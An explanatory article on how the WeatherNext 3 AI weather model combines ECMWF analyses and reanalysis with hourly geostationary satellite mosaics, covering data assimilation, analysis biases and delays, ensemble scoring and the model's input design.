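# How WeatherNext 3 uses satellite and station observations alongside reanalysis data

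## How forecasts get their starting point and why AI models learned from reanalysis

WeatherNext 3 is a computer model that forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead. It uses a neural network that learns from past examples, whereas traditional models solve the equations of physics. Google DeepMind and Google Research announced it on 3 September 2026 and released a technical paper, *WeatherNext 3*, the same month. Earlier global AI models took nearly all their information from analyses, which are complete gridded estimates of the atmosphere that weather centres make by correcting a physics-based forecast with observations. According to the paper, those models could not use additional, more recent observations, and their forecasts inherited any bias in the analyses.

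WeatherNext 3 adds observations to the analyses. Each forecast still begins from data that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces with its physics model. The system diagram in Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) shows hourly satellite images entering the network "alongside traditional historical analysis". During training, the model also learned to predict satellite-derived rainfall, weather station readings and tropical cyclone records. The announcement's statement that the model "learns directly from real-time observations" could be misread as meaning that it no longer uses physics-based estimates.

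### From scattered measurements to a complete grid

A physics-based model calculates how the atmosphere changes from one moment to the next, so it must start with the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a three-dimensional grid. Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From space to forecast* that local observations help predict the next few hours, while a forecast for several days ahead depends on information about the atmosphere worldwide. This has to include the atmosphere over oceans, deserts and polar regions, where surface instruments are sparse.

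ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million available to its forecasting system. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. These are too few to supply every starting value a forecast model needs. A global grid with a point every 0.1° (about 11 km at the equator) has roughly 6.5 million points at a single height, and the model needs several variables at many heights. The observations are also spread unevenly in space and time, and all of them contain errors.

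Weather centres close the gap with data assimilation, which combines observations with a short forecast. ECMWF's *Data assimilation* describes a repeating cycle. The centre runs its physics model forward a few hours from the previous estimate to produce a short forecast, which meteorologists call the background. The assimilation system compares the background with newly received observations and corrects it. The next forecast starts from this corrected grid, called the analysis. The Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Observations are the basis of it all* gives an example. To start a forecast at 12 UTC, the institute takes the prediction for 12 UTC from its 06 UTC forecast and corrects it with the 12 UTC observations.

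ECMWF's *Assimilation methods* describes the combination as a weighted average of the forecast and the observations, with weights that depend on their errors. For example, the background forecast might give 14 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, while a thermometer at the same spot reads 16 °C with a typical error of 0.5 °C. If the two errors are independent and neither source is biased, the best weights are proportional to one over the squared error, which gives the background a weight of 1 and the thermometer a weight of 4. The analysis is then (1 × 14 + 4 × 16) / 5 = 15.6 °C, with a typical error of about 0.45 °C, smaller than that of either source.

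A real system does this for millions of values at once. If the background is too warm at one grid point, it is probably too warm at neighbouring points, so a single reading can improve the estimate over a wider area. ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026) describes this as spreading observational information by using the physical model and knowledge of how errors in different variables correlate.

Satellite measurements are harder to compare with the background because satellites measure radiation, not temperature or humidity. Different gases absorb and emit radiation at different wavelengths, so the pattern across wavelengths contains information about the air below. An assimilation system can calculate the radiation the satellite would have recorded if the background were correct, then use the difference from the actual measurement to guide the correction.

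Observations also arrive at different times, which ECMWF handles with four-dimensional variational data assimilation, or 4D-Var, introduced there in 1997. According to ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on data assimilation, 4D-Var repeatedly adjusts the initial conditions of the short forecast, within the limits of physical laws, until the forecast agrees more closely with the observations in both space and time. Since 2010 ECMWF has also run several assimilations in parallel, with slightly altered observations and models, to estimate how uncertain the analysis is.

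Modigliani and colleagues write that without this regular correction, forecast skill would decline until a forecast was little better than an estimate from the local climate. But an analysis comes from the physics model as well as the instruments, so it can carry the model's biases. It also takes hours to arrive.

### Analysis, reanalysis and the difference between training and starting

ECMWF produces its daily analyses with the current version of its system, which it upgrades from time to time, so an archive of old analyses mixes changes in the weather with changes in the software. To make a reanalysis, ECMWF assimilates the observations from past decades again with one fixed system. The results are sometimes called "maps without gaps". ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on reanalysis describes the preparation, which includes digitising paper records and reprocessing old satellite data.

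ERA5, ECMWF's fifth-generation reanalysis, matters most for AI forecasting. It provides hourly data back to 1940 at a resolution of about 30 km and covers the atmosphere from the surface to the top. Its successor, ERA6, is due in 2027. ERA5 uses the same software throughout, but the record is not fully uniform because the instruments changed over the decades. The Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* warns that changes in the observing system created trends and variations with no physical cause, mainly at high altitudes. ERA5 also includes an uncertainty estimate, which helps users tell where observations dominate and where the values depend more on the physics model.

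The second dataset behind WeatherNext 3 comes from HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based system. Researchers label HRES data by forecast hour, so HRES-fc0 is the state at hour zero, the analysis the forecast starts from. A new one is available only every six hours, at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. To get hourly data, the WeatherNext developers fill the hours between with the first five hours of each HRES forecast and call the combined set HRES-fc0-5. Another product, HRES-an, includes an extra processing step that mainly affects surface temperature. ECMWF usually checks its forecasts against HRES-an, while Google checks WeatherNext 3 against HRES-fc0, so their scores are not always directly comparable.

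AI models use such data in two ways. During training, before the model goes into service, developers give it many past states of the atmosphere and what followed each one, and adjust it until its predictions improve. During initialization, at the start of every forecast, the trained model receives the latest available state and calculates forward from it. ERA5 suits training very well, but it is of no use for starting a live forecast because it becomes available about five days after the weather it describes.

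In daily use, a model trained on ERA5 starts from a current operational analysis. The two kinds of data are similar, but they differ in resolution and come from different versions of the physics model, so the network's inputs differ slightly from its training data. Developers can reduce this mismatch by training first on the long ERA5 record and then on operational analyses. WeatherNext 3 uses a version of this approach. Its early training stages used ERA5 for the years before 2016 and HRES-fc0-5 for later years, and its final stages used HRES data for the atmosphere.

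### Why complete grids suited neural networks

According to the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), the main characteristics of reanalysis are that it has no spatial gaps, uses the same assimilation system throughout, lies on a regular grid, and contains many variables that are physically consistent with one another. Each of these makes it easier to train a neural network.

One advantage of reanalysis data is their fixed grid. A typical neural network requires every example to have the same shape, with the same quantity in the same place. Raw observations don't fit this format because stations open and close, satellites in low orbit pass over different strips of the Earth at different times, and a new instrument may measure different wavelengths from the one it replaces. A developer who trains on raw observations has to design the network to handle missing and moving data.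 ECMWF already dealt with that problem when it assimilated the observations to produce ERA5.

Because reanalysis has no gaps, it can supply both the inputs and the correct answers for training. The network receives one or two recent states and predicts the state some hours later, often six. The reanalysis for that later time gives the correct value of every variable at every grid point, so nobody has to label the data. The prediction has the same form as the input, so the model can use its own output as the input for the next step. Sixty steps of six hours make a 15-day forecast. A model that predicted only weather station readings could not do this, because those readings alone do not describe the winds over the Pacific or the humidity at an altitude of 10 km.

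The last advantage of reanalysis is its length. Forty years of data at six-hour intervals contain about 58,000 successive states of the atmosphere. On a 0.25° grid, a common choice for AI models, each state has about a million points at every height. The record covers many winters, monsoons and storms, all reconstructed by the same method, so the network does not have to separate changes in the atmosphere from changes caused by software upgrades.

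Most current AI weather models, including ECMWF's own, have therefore been trained on ERA5. GraphCast, the first in Google's line of global models, came out in 2023 and produced a single forecast for each starting time. Single forecasts become smoother and lose fine detail at longer lead times, a weakness that Google's forecasting glossary calls blurring. This happens because a network that has to give one answer scores best with something close to the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm could end up in either of two places, the average is a weak smear between them. GenCast, published in *Nature* in 2025, instead generates a set of different possible forecasts.

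WeatherNext 2 followed on 17 November 2025 (Google, *WeatherNext 2*, 2025). It forecasts in six-hour steps on a 25 km grid. Its design, called a functional generative network (FGN), produces different forecasts through what Google describes as learned perturbations of the model. The network receives new random numbers at each step, and these vary the forecast. WeatherNext 3 builds on the same design.

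### AI models that already learned from observations

AI models for short-range rainfall had learned from measurements for years before 2026, so not all AI forecasting depended on reanalysis. Andrychowicz, Espeholt and colleagues (2023) describe atmospheric observations as the data with the highest fidelity and the lowest delay. They also write that, compared with the best physics-based probability forecasts, neural models that learned from observations had by then performed well only up to twelve hours ahead, and only for precipitation.

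Google Research's MetNet-3 predicts surface temperature, dew point (the temperature at which the air's moisture begins to condense), and wind speed and direction, as well as precipitation. It forecasts up to 24 hours ahead, with a prediction for every two minutes and a resolution of 1 to 4 km. Its predictions are much more finely spaced than ERA5's data in both space and time, so a network that learns only from ERA5 has no examples of such detail.

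MetNet-3, however, is a regional model that forecasts only a day ahead. The two limits are related, because over a week the weather in one region comes to depend on earlier conditions thousands of kilometres away, often over an ocean. A regional model can predict tomorrow's rain without representing all of those conditions, but a global model forecasting two weeks ahead needs to include them. Reanalysis provided global coverage, while direct observations provided local detail and recent information. For some years developers mostly used the two in separate models, but WeatherNext 3 combines them in one. Some experimental global models use no analyses and start from observations alone.

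WeatherNext 2 is a partial exception too. It takes only analysis data as input, but it also learned from historical cyclone records to predict the position, strength and size of tropical cyclones. The new features of WeatherNext 3 are therefore its use of satellite images as input and the wider range of observation-based data it learns to predict.

### Ensembles and how to score them

An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, for the same period. The more the members differ, the less certain the outcome. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, ENS, has 50 members that start from slightly different initial conditions, plus one that starts from the unaltered analysis. WeatherNext 3 starts from the analysis itself and gets its spread from random numbers inside the network and from using two separately trained copies of the model.

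An ensemble's score should reflect its spread as well as the error of its average, because the spread is part of the forecast. The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an ensemble, it equals the average distance between the members and the observation, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. Lower is better, and the score has the same unit as the forecast quantity.

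Suppose three members predict 18, 20 and 22 °C and the thermometer shows 21 °C. The members miss by 3, 1 and 1 °C, which averages 1.67 °C. The second part of the calculation pairs every member with every member, including itself. The nine pairings differ by 1.78 °C on average, and half of that is 0.89 °C. The CRPS is 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 °C.

If all three members had forecast 20 °C for the same day, the ensemble would have scored 1 °C, worse than the spread-out ensemble with the same average. For a single forecast, or an ensemble with no spread, the CRPS is just the absolute error. Too much spread also worsens the score, and members of 10, 20 and 30 °C, which also average 20 °C, would have scored 2.56 °C. An ensemble of 20, 21 and 22 °C would have had the best of these scores, 0.22 °C.

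A "fair" version of the CRPS corrects for the small size of an ensemble by leaving out the pairings of a member with itself. In the three-member example, it gives 0.33 °C instead of 0.78 °C. With about 50 members, the two versions differ little. Google mostly reports the ordinary version for WeatherNext 3, arguing that it better reflects the forecasts users receive.

Forecasters use the Brier score for yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than 1 mm of rain will fall in six hours. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over many forecasts. If 70% of the members predict more than 1 mm and that much falls, the forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If less falls, it scores 0.7² = 0.49. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

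The CRPS combines the Brier scores for every possible threshold. For the three-member temperature forecast, we could take the forecast probability that the temperature would stay below each threshold and calculate a Brier score from it. Adding these scores up across the whole temperature scale gives the CRPS of 0.78 °C again. Brier scores at individual thresholds can show that a model separates dry weather from light rain well but is weaker on heavier rain, a difference that a single CRPS figure would hide.

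## Measured errors and delays in analysis data

*WeatherNext 3* lists three faults in the analyses that earlier AI models relied on. The analyses have known biases, particularly in rainfall and surface temperature, and they reach users hours late. The assimilation system also uses some observations only indirectly, including those from geostationary satellites, and so loses part of their information. ECMWF's own documents and comparisons with measurements support all three points, although the second and third need some qualification.

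### Bias in rainfall and surface temperature

*An evaluation of ERA5 precipitation for climate monitoring* (Lavers, Simmons and colleagues, 2022) compared ERA5's daily precipitation with measurements from 5,637 stations between 2001 and 2020. ERA5 generally had too much rain. Its random errors were smallest outside the tropics in winter and grew there in summer. They were largest in the tropics, where their location shifted over the year with the main belt of tropical rain. ERA5 generally placed extreme rainfall correctly but underestimated the highest station totals. The researchers recommend using ERA5 to monitor precipitation mainly outside the tropics.

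This pattern reflects how the physics model produces rain. Winter rain outside the tropics comes mostly from weather systems hundreds of kilometres across, which a 30 km grid can represent. Much tropical and summer rain falls from showers and thunderstorms only a few kilometres wide. The model cannot calculate the air currents inside each storm, so it uses approximate formulas to estimate the rain these storms produce in each grid cell. The University of Toronto's *ERA5* page describes the reanalysis's total precipitation as the sum of this convective rain and the large-scale rain from the model's cloud scheme.

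Pressure and upper-air wind vary more smoothly, so the grid represents them better. Balloons, aircraft and satellites also provide many observations that assimilation can use to correct them. Rainfall gets much less direct correction. ERA5's rainfall values come from short forecasts. *An improved estimate of daily precipitation from the ERA5 reanalysis* describes these values as valuable outside the tropics but less useful within them. Even when a forecast starts with accurate temperature, wind and humidity, its cloud formulas can produce the wrong amount of rain.

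Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Global-scale ERA5 product precipitation and temperature evaluation*, also found that ERA5 represented near-surface temperature better than precipitation. They compared about 70 years of monthly values with CRU TS, a gridded dataset made from station measurements. The two agreed well in most regions but less well where stations were sparse. CRU TS is also less reliable in those regions, so the weaker agreement doesn't necessarily mean that ERA5 is worse there. Monthly averages can also hide daily errors. If ERA5 were 3 °C too warm on half the days and 3 °C too cold on the rest, its monthly average would be correct.

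A comparison with individual station readings avoids that problem. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) made one for *RealBench*, a test of AI weather models, using 2025 data from more than 10,000 stations. They measured the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference, which gives extra weight to large errors. It was 2.14 °C for temperature, 2.52 °C for dew point, 1.97 m/s for wind speed and 2.14 hPa for sea-level pressure. The temperature and dew point differences were larger in complex terrain.

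Some of this difference comes from scale rather than bias, because ERA5 gives one value for a grid cell tens of kilometres wide, while a thermometer measures the air at one spot. If a station stands in a valley 500 m below the average height of its cell, and temperature falls by 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, the station will be about 3 °C warmer than the cell average even if the analysis is perfect. Someone who used the cell average as a forecast for that valley would still get a temperature about 3 °C too low.

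A neural network trained to match an analysis learns to reproduce such errors. If gauges in a region average 4 mm of rain a day and ERA5 has 5 mm, a network that learns from ERA5 will score best in training by forecasting about 5 mm. More training on the same data cannot correct this. The exact error figures for ERA5 do not apply to the HRES analyses from which WeatherNext 3's forecasts start, because the two datasets differ in resolution and model version.

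### How old the newest analysis is

ECMWF's delivery schedule, last updated on 12 May 2026, lists the 00 UTC analysis for 05:40 UTC and the 06, 12 and 18 UTC analyses for 11:40, 17:40 and 23:40. Each analysis is therefore 5 hours and 40 minutes old on delivery and remains the newest available for another six hours. At 11:30 UTC, for example, a forecaster still has to use the 00 UTC analysis, which is eleven and a half hours old.

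*WeatherNext 3* gives almost the same range, 6 to 12 hours. It counts 3 hours for observations made after the time of the analysis and another 3 for producing and publishing the result. The analysis is therefore 6 hours old when it is published and 12 hours old by the time the next one replaces it.

ECMWF could publish its analysis sooner by waiting for fewer observations or doing less computing, but either would make the analysis less accurate. Lean, Bonavita and colleagues describe this trade-off in *Continuous data assimilation for the IFS*, an article about ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System. Until 2019, the midnight analysis included observations from 21 to 03 UTC. Computation began at around 04 UTC, once more of the observations had arrived, and took about an hour.

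In June 2019 ECMWF began adding new observations while 4D-Var was already running. 4D-Var works in several rounds of about 15 minutes each, and every round can now include data that arrived during the previous one. *Use of AMVs in the ECMWF model*, from NWP SAF, a European project on using satellite data in forecasting, gives the new observation window as 3 hours before to 4 hours 25 minutes after the analysis time. The WeatherNext 3 paper's figure of 3 hours is therefore too low for the analyses that start ECMWF's main forecasts.

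As a result, an analysis contains information from after its nominal time. When the midnight analysis arrives at 05:40, its newest observations are only an hour and a quarter old. The grid still describes midnight, but 4D-Var has adjusted it so that a short forecast from midnight agrees with observations made up to 04:25. The first few hours of the HRES forecast, which WeatherNext 3 also uses, benefit from those later observations. But few observations are available from near the end of the window, because one made at 04:00 or later has at most 25 minutes to reach ECMWF. Lean and colleagues show that those arriving in time include aircraft reports and data from polar-orbiting satellites near ground stations.

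Observations that miss the deadline still help later forecasts. ECMWF runs a second assimilation that waits longer for data, and uses the result to make the background for the next main analysis.

Lean and colleagues tested the 2019 change over six months of past weather. The main analysis used about 14% more observations, and forecasts improved by the equivalent of 2 to 3 hours of lead time. Part of the gain came from an extra round of computation rather than from newer observations, but the result still shows that an hour or two of additional data can improve a global forecast for several days ahead.

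The UK's Met Office (2025) similarly runs its global assimilation every six hours, but updates its regional UK system every hour. Physics-based forecasts also take time to compute after the analysis is ready. ECMWF delivers the first day of its midnight ensemble forecast, ENS, at 06:40 and the fifteenth day at 07:40.

Google says in its announcement of WeatherNext 3 that the delay can cause biases, whereas the paper treats delay and bias as separate faults. The paper's distinction is clearer, because even if ECMWF could publish every analysis instantly, the physics model would still produce too much rain in some places. When an analysis is late, a forecast for this evening has to start from this morning's weather. This gives errors more time to grow, but they need not always have the same sign. Newer observations can shorten the delay, but correcting a bias requires better target data or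 a better model.

### How ECMWF uses geostationary images

Geostationary satellites photograph the same part of the Earth throughout the day. *Benefits of assimilating clear-sky GEO radiances at higher spatial and temporal density*, by Schröttle, Lupu and colleagues, describes how ECMWF uses them. The satellites observe structures as small as 1 km and update every 10 minutes. ECMWF extracts two kinds of information from them, only one of which fits the WeatherNext 3 paper's description of indirect assimilation.

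Software estimates wind from satellite images by following a cloud from one image to the next and calculating its speed. A cloud that moves 18 km in half an hour gives a wind estimate of 10 m/s. The assimilation system receives this estimate, not the image. *Using model cloud information to reassign low level AMVs for NWP* (Katie Lean, 2021) identifies two main uncertainties. The height of the cloud is hard to determine, and clouds do not always drift with the air. For example, a cloud above a mountain ridge can stay in place while strong wind blows through it.

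ECMWF partly relies on its physics model to set the height of low-level satellite winds. *Using Model Cloud Information to Reassign Low-Level Atmospheric Motion Vectors* (Lean and Bormann, 2023) found that winds placed above the model's cloud differed more from the background, the model's short-range forecast. ECMWF now moves such winds to the average level of the model's cloud. If the model has the cloud at the wrong height, the correction can put a good wind measurement at the wrong height too.

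ECMWF leaves many of these winds out of its analysis. According to NWP SAF, it rejects all geostationary winds over land below the 500 hPa pressure level, roughly 5.5 km up. It also rejects winds from the edges of each satellite's view. It then groups the remaining winds into boxes of 200 km by 200 km, with separate boxes for different heights, and keeps only the wind with the best quality rating in each box.

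The other kind of information is infrared radiation from cloud-free areas. ECMWF assimilates it directly, comparing the background with the radiation itself. The measurements show where the air is moist or dry. They also improve the wind, because 4D-Var can adjust it until moist and dry air move in the model as they do in the observations.

Even in clear areas, ECMWF uses only a small sample of the data. In early 2026 it still used measurements only once an hour and 125 km apart. The Cycle 50r1 upgrade that May reduced the spacing to 75 km, which allows almost three times as many measurements in the same area. The analyses used in WeatherNext 3's tests on 2024 weather predate this change.

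Weather centres have good reasons to leave some data out. *Recent progress in all-sky radiance assimilation* (2019) explains that they long rejected most satellite observations affected by cloud because neither the forecasts nor the conversion from model values to radiation was accurate enough there. ECMWF now uses some satellite measurements in cloud and rain, but it still takes geostationary infrared data only from clear sky. Centres also thin the data because neighbouring measurements often share the same error, and a system that treated them as independent would give them too much weight.

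The omitted data still contain useful information. When Schröttle and colleagues tested the 75 km spacing from 1 December 2022 to 15 January 2023, forecasts of temperature, humidity and wind improved up to five days ahead. The largest gains were in the southern hemisphere, where other observations are sparser. Using images every 30 minutes instead of every hour also helped, especially with wind. The researchers checked the forecasts against ECMWF's own analyses, so the results are not independent of the assimilation system. Still, the results suggest that a physics-based system can recover some of the lost information without a neural network.

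Quality control can also remove good data. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* warns that the system rejects observations that contradict the background, which can be counter-productive. In its example, a correct reading from a buoy near a hurricane may look like an instrument fault if the background has the storm too weak or in the wrong place.

Still, a satellite image cannot replace an analysis, which combines many kinds of measurement. The image may show a large area of high cloud, but not the surface pressure or the wind below. Geostationary satellites also cover only the tropics and middle latitudes, so data for the polar regions have to come from other sources. Modigliani and colleagues emphasise that measurements from the ground, the sea and the air help to calibrate satellite instruments and detect their biases.

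They also stress that the analysis is physically consistent. If pressure and wind don't match, for instance, a physics-based forecast will produce artificial waves in its first hours. WeatherNext 3 keeps these benefits by adding satellite images to the analysis.

### AI models started from operational analyses

*RealBench* also tested how AI models perform with the analyses available in daily use. Li and colleagues ran seven models for 2025, a year absent from their training data, starting from ERA5 and from ECMWF's operational analyses. They scored each set of forecasts against the same kind of data it had started from. They also compared the forecasts that started from operational analyses with station readings. The temperature errors of GraphCast, Google's 2023 model, are typical:

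| GraphCast's root-mean-square error for temperature near the ground | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started from ERA5, checked against ERA5 | 0.70 °C | 1.51 °C | 2.75 °C |
| Started from operational analysis, checked against operational analysis | 0.89 °C | 1.55 °C | 2.72 °C |
| Started from operational analysis, checked against stations | 2.33 °C | 2.86 °C | 4.28 °C |

Li and colleagues tested seven models with ERA5 and with operational analyses. On day 1, temperature errors near the ground were 16% to 27% higher with operational analyses for all seven, but most of the difference had gone by day 10. Errors in the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns, were the same or lower with operational analyses over the first five days. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that accuracy falls systematically when models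 move from ERA5 to operational analyses.

The comparison also changes the starting data and the reference data at the same time. For some models, the researchers used versions that their developers had trained further on operational analyses. The test does not measure the effect of waiting for data, because it counts lead time from the time of the analysis.

The difference between grids and stations is much larger. GraphCast's day-1 error rose from 0.89 to 2.33 °C when station readings replaced the operational analysis as the reference. ERA5 differs from the stations by 2.14 °C, so much of the apparent forecast error was probably already present in the analysis data. The figures are not fully comparable, because the grid scores cover the whole globe, while the stations are all on land and most numerous in North America and Europe.

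Changing the starting data had mixed effects on tropical cyclone forecasts. The average five-day position error of Aurora, a model from Microsoft, fell from 428 to 338 km when it started from an operational analysis, but Aurora's developers had also trained that version further on operational data. GraphCast's error fell from 59 to 53 km on day 1 but rose from 320 to 371 km on day 5. With either starting point, all seven models made the storms too weak, with average central pressure 10 to 40 hPa too high. Li and colleagues attribute the differences between models largely to grid resolution, which more recent starting data would not change.

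## How WeatherNext 3 takes in satellite images

The newest satellite images that WeatherNext 3 uses are about an hour old. They enter the neural network as gridded data alongside the analysis, without another program first converting them into winds or temperatures.

### The satellite mosaic

Google combines images from several geostationary satellites, which orbit about 36,000 km above the equator, into a mosaic that covers all longitudes. According to *WeatherNext 3*, the live version uses the American satellites GOES-18 and GOES-19, the European Meteosat-9 and Meteosat-11, and the Japanese Himawari-8 and Himawari-9. On its product page, also called *WeatherNext 3*, Google DeepMind counts five satellites instead of six, probably because the two Himawari satellites share one position and one is a backup.

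The mosaic has 11 channels, each recording radiation around a different wavelength, from 0.64 to 13.3 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre).

| Wavelength | Source of the radiation | What it helps to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64, 0.863 and 1.61 µm | Reflected sunlight | Cloud thickness, haze and vegetation; at 1.61 µm, also the difference between snow and water cloud |
| 3.83 µm | Sunlight and heat by day, heat at night | Fog and low cloud at night, fires |
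| 6.20 and 7.33 µm | Water vapour | Humidity at high and middle levels |
| 8.59 µm | Surface and cloud tops | Ice or water in cloud tops, dust, volcanic ash |
| 9.62 µm | Ozone, surface and cloud tops | Ozone, mostly in the stratosphere |
| 11.20 and 12.40 µm | Surface and cloud tops | Temperature of the land, the sea or the top of a cloud |
| 13.30 µm | Carbon dioxide, surface and cloud tops | Height of cloud tops, air temperature |

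For example, the 11.20 µm channel might show 17 °C over clear sea and −63 °C over a nearby thunderstorm. If the air cools by 6.5 °C per kilometre, the top of the storm is about 12 km high. Thick cloud blocks the infrared radiation from the air below it. The three sunlight channels are dark at night. The network also receives the calculated incoming sunlight for every hour, which should help it distinguish night from a dark sea surface.

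Google puts all of this on a 0.1° grid, so each mosaic contains about 71 million values (6.5 million points in 11 channels). The satellites provide much more detail. GOES-19 delivers images with a resolution of 2 km every 10 minutes, and near the equator about 30 of its pixels fit into one cell of the mosaic. WeatherNext 3 also takes only one mosaic an hour, so a shower that lasts less than half an hour may not appear in any mosaic.

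The satellites view high latitudes at a very shallow angle and cannot view anything beyond about 81°. NOAA's *Global Mosaic of Geostationary Satellite Imagery*, a similar product from the US weather and ocean agency, covers 60°N to 60°S, though another NOAA page describes the data as valid to 71°. The WeatherNext 3 paper gives no latitude limit for Google's mosaic, which relies on the same kind of satellites. Regions beyond 60° make up 13% of the Earth's surface, and those beyond 71° about 5%. NOAA's mosaic also takes two to three hours to reach users, and a delay that long would remove much of the images' advantage over an analysis.

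Google has released its mosaic publicly as SatWeave, so researchers can train their own models on the images that WeatherNext 3 uses. *PARDIG* (Shalev, Rasp and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Google's precipitation estimate of the same name, describes the public version. SatWeave has 17 channels on a 0.1° grid, with an image every 30 minutes from 2016 to 2025 and every hour since then. The archive combines several generations of satellites, whose instruments do not all measure at exactly the same wavelengths.

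### An earlier rain forecast from the same images

Google had already used this mosaic for short-range rain forecasts. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues, 2025) presents Global MetNet, a neural network that forecasts rain up to 12 hours ahead in 15-minute steps. The team designed it mainly for countries with few ground radars, and Google Search uses it. Like WeatherNext 3, it combines geostationary images with HRES data.

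The researchers also trained a version without the images. In tests from June 2023 to May 2024, Global MetNet forecast rain better than this version at every lead time and rain rate, though for very light rain the difference was small after about 12 hours. The researchers did not train the two versions on exactly the same rainfall data, so the images may not explain the whole difference. But a benefit that shrinks within half a day is plausible, because an image shows current showers, most of which soon disappear.

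Another version of Global MetNet also received ground radar data, which improved its forecasts only in regions with radars, such as the United States. A global model gains more from an instrument that covers most of the planet, even if it measures rain less directly than radar.

### What "raw" means

WeatherNext 3 takes in calibrated satellite images, which means that software has already converted the signals from the satellites' detectors into physical units. Shalev and colleagues describe SatWeave as a combination of such images, although Google DeepMind's product page says that the model "draws directly from raw satellite imagery". According to Google's catalogue entry for GOES-19, the sunlight channels give the share of light that the Earth reflects, adjusted for the height of the Sun. The infrared channels give a brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would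 give off the measured radiation. Google then transfers each satellite's view to a latitude-longitude grid and joins the views.

The images are less processed than the cloud-tracked winds and thinned clear-sky measurements that ECMWF takes from them. WeatherNext 3 receives a value about every 11 km, in both cloudy and clear sky. That is about 130 times as many points in the same area as ECMWF's 125 km spacing gave before May 2026.

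One drawback is that the network lacks the physical radiation calculation and the estimate of measurement errors that data assimilation includes. It has to learn from past cases how patterns in the images relate to the atmosphere and how much weight to give them.

### Matching the images with the analysis

For each forecast, WeatherNext 3 needs two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and the 12 most recent hourly mosaics. Each state has six mosaics, one from the hour of the state and one from each of the next five hours.

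In the paper's example, a forecast starts at 14 UTC. The newest mosaic is from 13 UTC, so the newest six cover 08 to 13 UTC and the matching state must be for 08 UTC. The latest analysis available is for 06 UTC, so Google uses the two-hour HRES forecast from that time. Likewise, the earlier state is for 02 UTC, comes from a two-hour forecast that began at 00 UTC, and is paired with the mosaics from 02 to 07 UTC.

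An hour later, everything moves forward by one hour. The pattern repeats when the next analysis arrives:

| Start of the forecast (UTC) | Newest six mosaics (UTC) | Source of the later atmospheric state |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 06 to 11 | 06 UTC analysis |
| 13 | 07 to 12 | 1-hour HRES forecast from 06 UTC |
| 14 | 08 to 13 | 2-hour HRES forecast from 06 UTC |
| 15 | 09 to 14 | 3-hour HRES forecast from 06 UTC |
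| 16 | 10 to 15 | 4-hour HRES forecast from 06 UTC |
| 17 | 11 to 16 | 5-hour HRES forecast from 06 UTC |
| 18 | 12 to 17 | 12 UTC analysis |

Five out of six starts therefore use a short forecast from a physics model instead of an analysis. Between 12 and 17 UTC, all the information about pressure, wind and temperature comes from the same ECMWF analysis, and only the images are new. If that analysis misplaces a storm, the HRES forecasts for the next five hours will probably misplace it too. The network can correct the error only as far as the images show it.

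Some of the images also overlap in time with observations that ECMWF has used. The 06 UTC analysis uses observations up to about 10:25. For the 14 UTC start, the mosaics from 08 to 10 UTC can add detail that data assimilation left out, but only those from 11 to 13 UTC show weather after that cutoff. By the 17 UTC start, the newest six mosaics are all later than the observations in the analysis.

Google names each forecast after the hour of its later atmospheric state, so the forecast that starts at 14 UTC is the 08 UTC run. According to Google's user guide, only the 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC runs extend to 15 days. The others end 48 hours after the hour in their name. The paper assumes that a forecast becomes available seven hours after the hour in its name, which would leave about 41 hours of these shorter runs still ahead.

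### Observations that arrive only through the analysis

Geostationary satellite images are the only observations that WeatherNext 3 receives directly when making a live forecast. Measurements from balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and polar-orbiting satellites reach the model only if ECMWF has used them to make its analysis. The same applies to the latest weather station readings, which the model learns to predict but does not receive as input.

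The most important satellite instruments missing from the direct input are microwave sounders. They measure radiation from different layers of the atmosphere, and most clouds block microwaves much less than infrared radiation. They can therefore provide information about temperature and humidity where a geostationary image shows only the top of a cloud. Microwave measurements contribute to the rainfall estimates that WeatherNext 3 learns to predict, which affects its training but not the data from which a forecast starts. Shalev and colleagues left microwave measurements out of the near-real-time version of PARDIG and write that adding them would require more infrastructure work.

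For example, if a weather balloon launched at 12 UTC measures a much stronger jet stream than HRES predicted, the forecasts that start between 13 and 17 UTC do not include this measurement. It can affect WeatherNext 3 only from 18 UTC, when the 12 UTC analysis becomes part of the input. Near the poles, where the mosaic has no data, the model receives no new data between analyses.

### From two grids to one mesh

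The input data come on two grids. The coarse grid, with 0.25° spacing, includes all the variables. The fine grid, with 0.1° spacing, includes only surface variables and satellite images, so the images enter the network twice. At every point on the fine grid, the 12 mosaics provide 132 values and the two HRES states provide 24. The coarse grid adds 156 values for the air above, from six variables at 13 pressure levels and two times. The network also receives fixed information such as the height of the ground and whether a point is on land or sea.

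Each grid has its own encoder, a part of the network that turns the values at every point into 1,024 new numbers, called features. Training determines what these features represent. The encoder then passes them to a mesh that both grids share. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. Splitting every triangle into four smaller ones, six times over, gives 40,962 nodes about 110 km apart. The nodes are spread almost evenly around the globe, unlike the points on a latitude-longitude grid, which are closer together near the poles.

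The network adds the mesh features from both grids. Every node then has a single set of 1,024 numbers that combines the images with the analysis. This design lets Google use data with different resolutions without converting them all to one grid.

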